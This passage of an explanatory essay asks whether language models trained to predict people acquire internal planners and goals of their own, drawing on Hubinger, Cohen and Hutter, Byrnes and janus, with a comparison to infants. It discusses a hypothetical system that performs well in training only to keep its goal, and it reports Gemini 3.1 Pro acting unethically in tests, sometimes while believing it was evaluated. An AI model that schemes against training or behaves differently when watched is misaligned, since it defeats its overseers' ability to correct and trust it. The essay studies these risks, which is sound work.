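bits. Suppose every bit of search costs 50 bits of training, so that f(x) = 50x. If there are 10 situations, an extra bit of search takes 5 bits of preparation away from each, so it isn't worth building. If there are 1,000 situations, it takes away only 0.05 bits and is well worth it. The total amount of training, P, limits how much search the system can acquire, but variety determines whether search is worth acquiring.

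Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. When the task is to predict people, the most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different response. A rule about walking round the nearer end of an obstacle works in many kitchens, so preparation for one situation also helps with others. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a pressure against learning an optimizer, because training that penalises slow computation should favour rules of thumb that the system can apply quickly.

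A language model can do only a limited number of steps of computation for each piece of a word, which restricts how far it can search before it answers. Yudkowsky points out that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had perhaps 200 steps per piece to predict text that people had spent hours or days writing. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can store intermediate results and continue from them.

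Whether the planner must be an optimizer therefore depends on how hard the planning is. A simple rule is enough to get around a chair in a kitchen. A long series of locked doors and single-use keys is much harder to solve without trying some possibilities, unless the planner has learned a shortcut from similar puzzles. But a predictor only has to find the actions that people take. janus observes that people in the training data seldom choose the best action for their goals, because they have limited time and follow habits. A system with a perfect planner would predict such people badly unless it also accounted for how they fall short.

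### From someone else's goal to a goal of its own

Nothing so far implies that a predictor that searches for ways to reach a goal also pursues that goal. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the computer scientists Cohen and Hutter respond to Yudkowsky's argument that a system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. They accept that it might contain a planner, but point out that a planner only returns a plan, and that someone or something must first supply a goal, a set of possible actions, and information about what those actions would do. If the plan for manufacturing computers involves sending emails and paying from a bank account, someone still has to send the emails and make the payments.

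To steer the system, the planner would have to choose among the system's own outputs based on their effects on the world, and keep the same goal from one text to the next. Predicting the man's route to the fridge requires neither, because that plan consists of the man's actions.

Cohen and Hutter's distinction is less clear for a chatbot, because its predictions are also its outputs. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, contrasts this with the human brain. A person who predicts what someone else will say has predicted a sound, but needs quite different signals to move their own mouth. A language model can output the word it predicts. If the model is predicting a character who plans to send an email, and other software sends whatever email the model writes, the character's plan takes effect. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* raises a similar concern about models that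 learn to predict people who seek power. The goal in such a case comes from whoever the model is predicting, and a different prompt could replace it, but the model can still do harm while it acts on that goal.

One argument that a predictor would have a lasting goal is that a system with limited resources has to choose what to think about, and should choose in whatever way leads to accurate predictions. The part that makes these choices would then have accuracy as its goal, and might discover that controlling people and computers would help. Cohen and Hutter, who trace this argument to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, reply that this part would have no reason to believe it could affect the world, because its past choices would have had visible effects only within the computation that produced each prediction. The simplest model that fits this experience covers only that computation, and a model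 that also covered the outside world would need extra complexity that had never been useful.

janus makes a compatible point about training. While a model learns to predict text, nobody carries out its outputs and scores the consequences. Training therefore gives it no incentive to make future text easier to predict or to avoid being switched off.

Hubinger and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a system has its own goal and performs well in training only to keep training from changing that goal. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would last in a system that learns by imitation. Such a system would still need a part that works out what a person would do. The scheming part could do nothing useful during training except approve that answer, which takes no intelligence, so further training should convert it to something that improves the predictions. They admit that this argument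 isn't conclusive, because the two parts might share parameters. They also note that the original examples involved reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, rather than imitation.

The case for a lasting goal is stronger with reinforcement learning, which companies commonly use in post-training. The model's outputs then count as actions, and their results change its parameters. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that an AI system can achieve impressive things in only two practical ways. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that bring about outcomes it wants. Byrnes thinks imitation does not make a system ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless. He expects the danger to come from attempts to go far beyond what people have already done, which he thinks only the second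 method can achieve.

In 2025 Byrnes attributed almost all of language models' competence to imitation. In his partly made-up example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof starts at 10⁻⁵⁰ and rises to 0.1% after it learns to predict text, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Predicting text accounts for 47 of the 49 or so factors of ten. But the later stages, which select for results, raise the success rate from 0.1% to 30%. Even if they add little ability by Byrnes's measure, they could greatly affect what the model uses its ability for. Byrnes says that more reinforcement learning would be a reason to worry more about scheming. A commenter on the 2026 essay replies that a system might keep human-like goals from its earlier imitation even as it learned to pursue outcomes.

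*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) proposes a route to goals that doesn't depend on a reward. A system that predicts its own behaviour may learn that some of its predictions come true because it makes them. For example, a person who believes she will pick up a glass of water usually does. The essay defines a goal as something that a system expects to happen and that depends on its own actions, such as "I will be hydrated". The second condition rules out predictions like "the sun will rise". The essay acknowledges that this definition leaves out long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. These goals matter most to the proposal because a system would have to pursue them through many obstacles.

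The essay's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro. In tests by Google DeepMind, the model often recognised that a situation was artificial and behaved unethically anyway, including about a quarter of the time when it thought it was being evaluated. The essay suggests that the model was continuing the scenario in the way that seemed to fit best. If so, it was following the story rather than a settled preference of its own, which is closer to janus's picture than to pursuing a lasting goal.

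### How far the comparison with infants goes

In the infant films and the adult mazes, viewers can see the best path at a glance. Success at these tasks can show that an observer doesn't need to copy an agent's thoughts, but not that she could predict the agent without searching if the best action were hard to find. Adults who had to work out which word an agent was spelling checked only a few possibilities and made mistakes as a result. To predict a skilled agent more accurately than these adults did, a system might need to search more thoroughly or have much more experience.

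A language model may learn from billions of examples, while an infant has watched people for only a few months. The model can therefore rely on stored responses in many situations where an infant would need a general principle, but its training also has more opportunity to build a planner for situations those responses don't cover. Alexander adds that the brain may also learn by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If so, an infant's training includes far more than the actions she has watched, although it still differs from a language model's.

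The comparison is least informative about whether a predictor would acquire goals. Infants want food and comfort before they can predict where anyone is going, so studying them cannot show whether learning to predict would give goals to a system that had none. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns where the queue leads, but she won't want to join it unless she already wants ice cream or wants to do what Ahmed does.

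If simulation theory is right, people predict what others will do by reusing the planner that guides their own actions. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system could do the reverse, first developing a planner to predict others and then using it to pursue a goal of its own. The experiments with infants and adults don't test this possibility, because every participant already had goals and could act on them.
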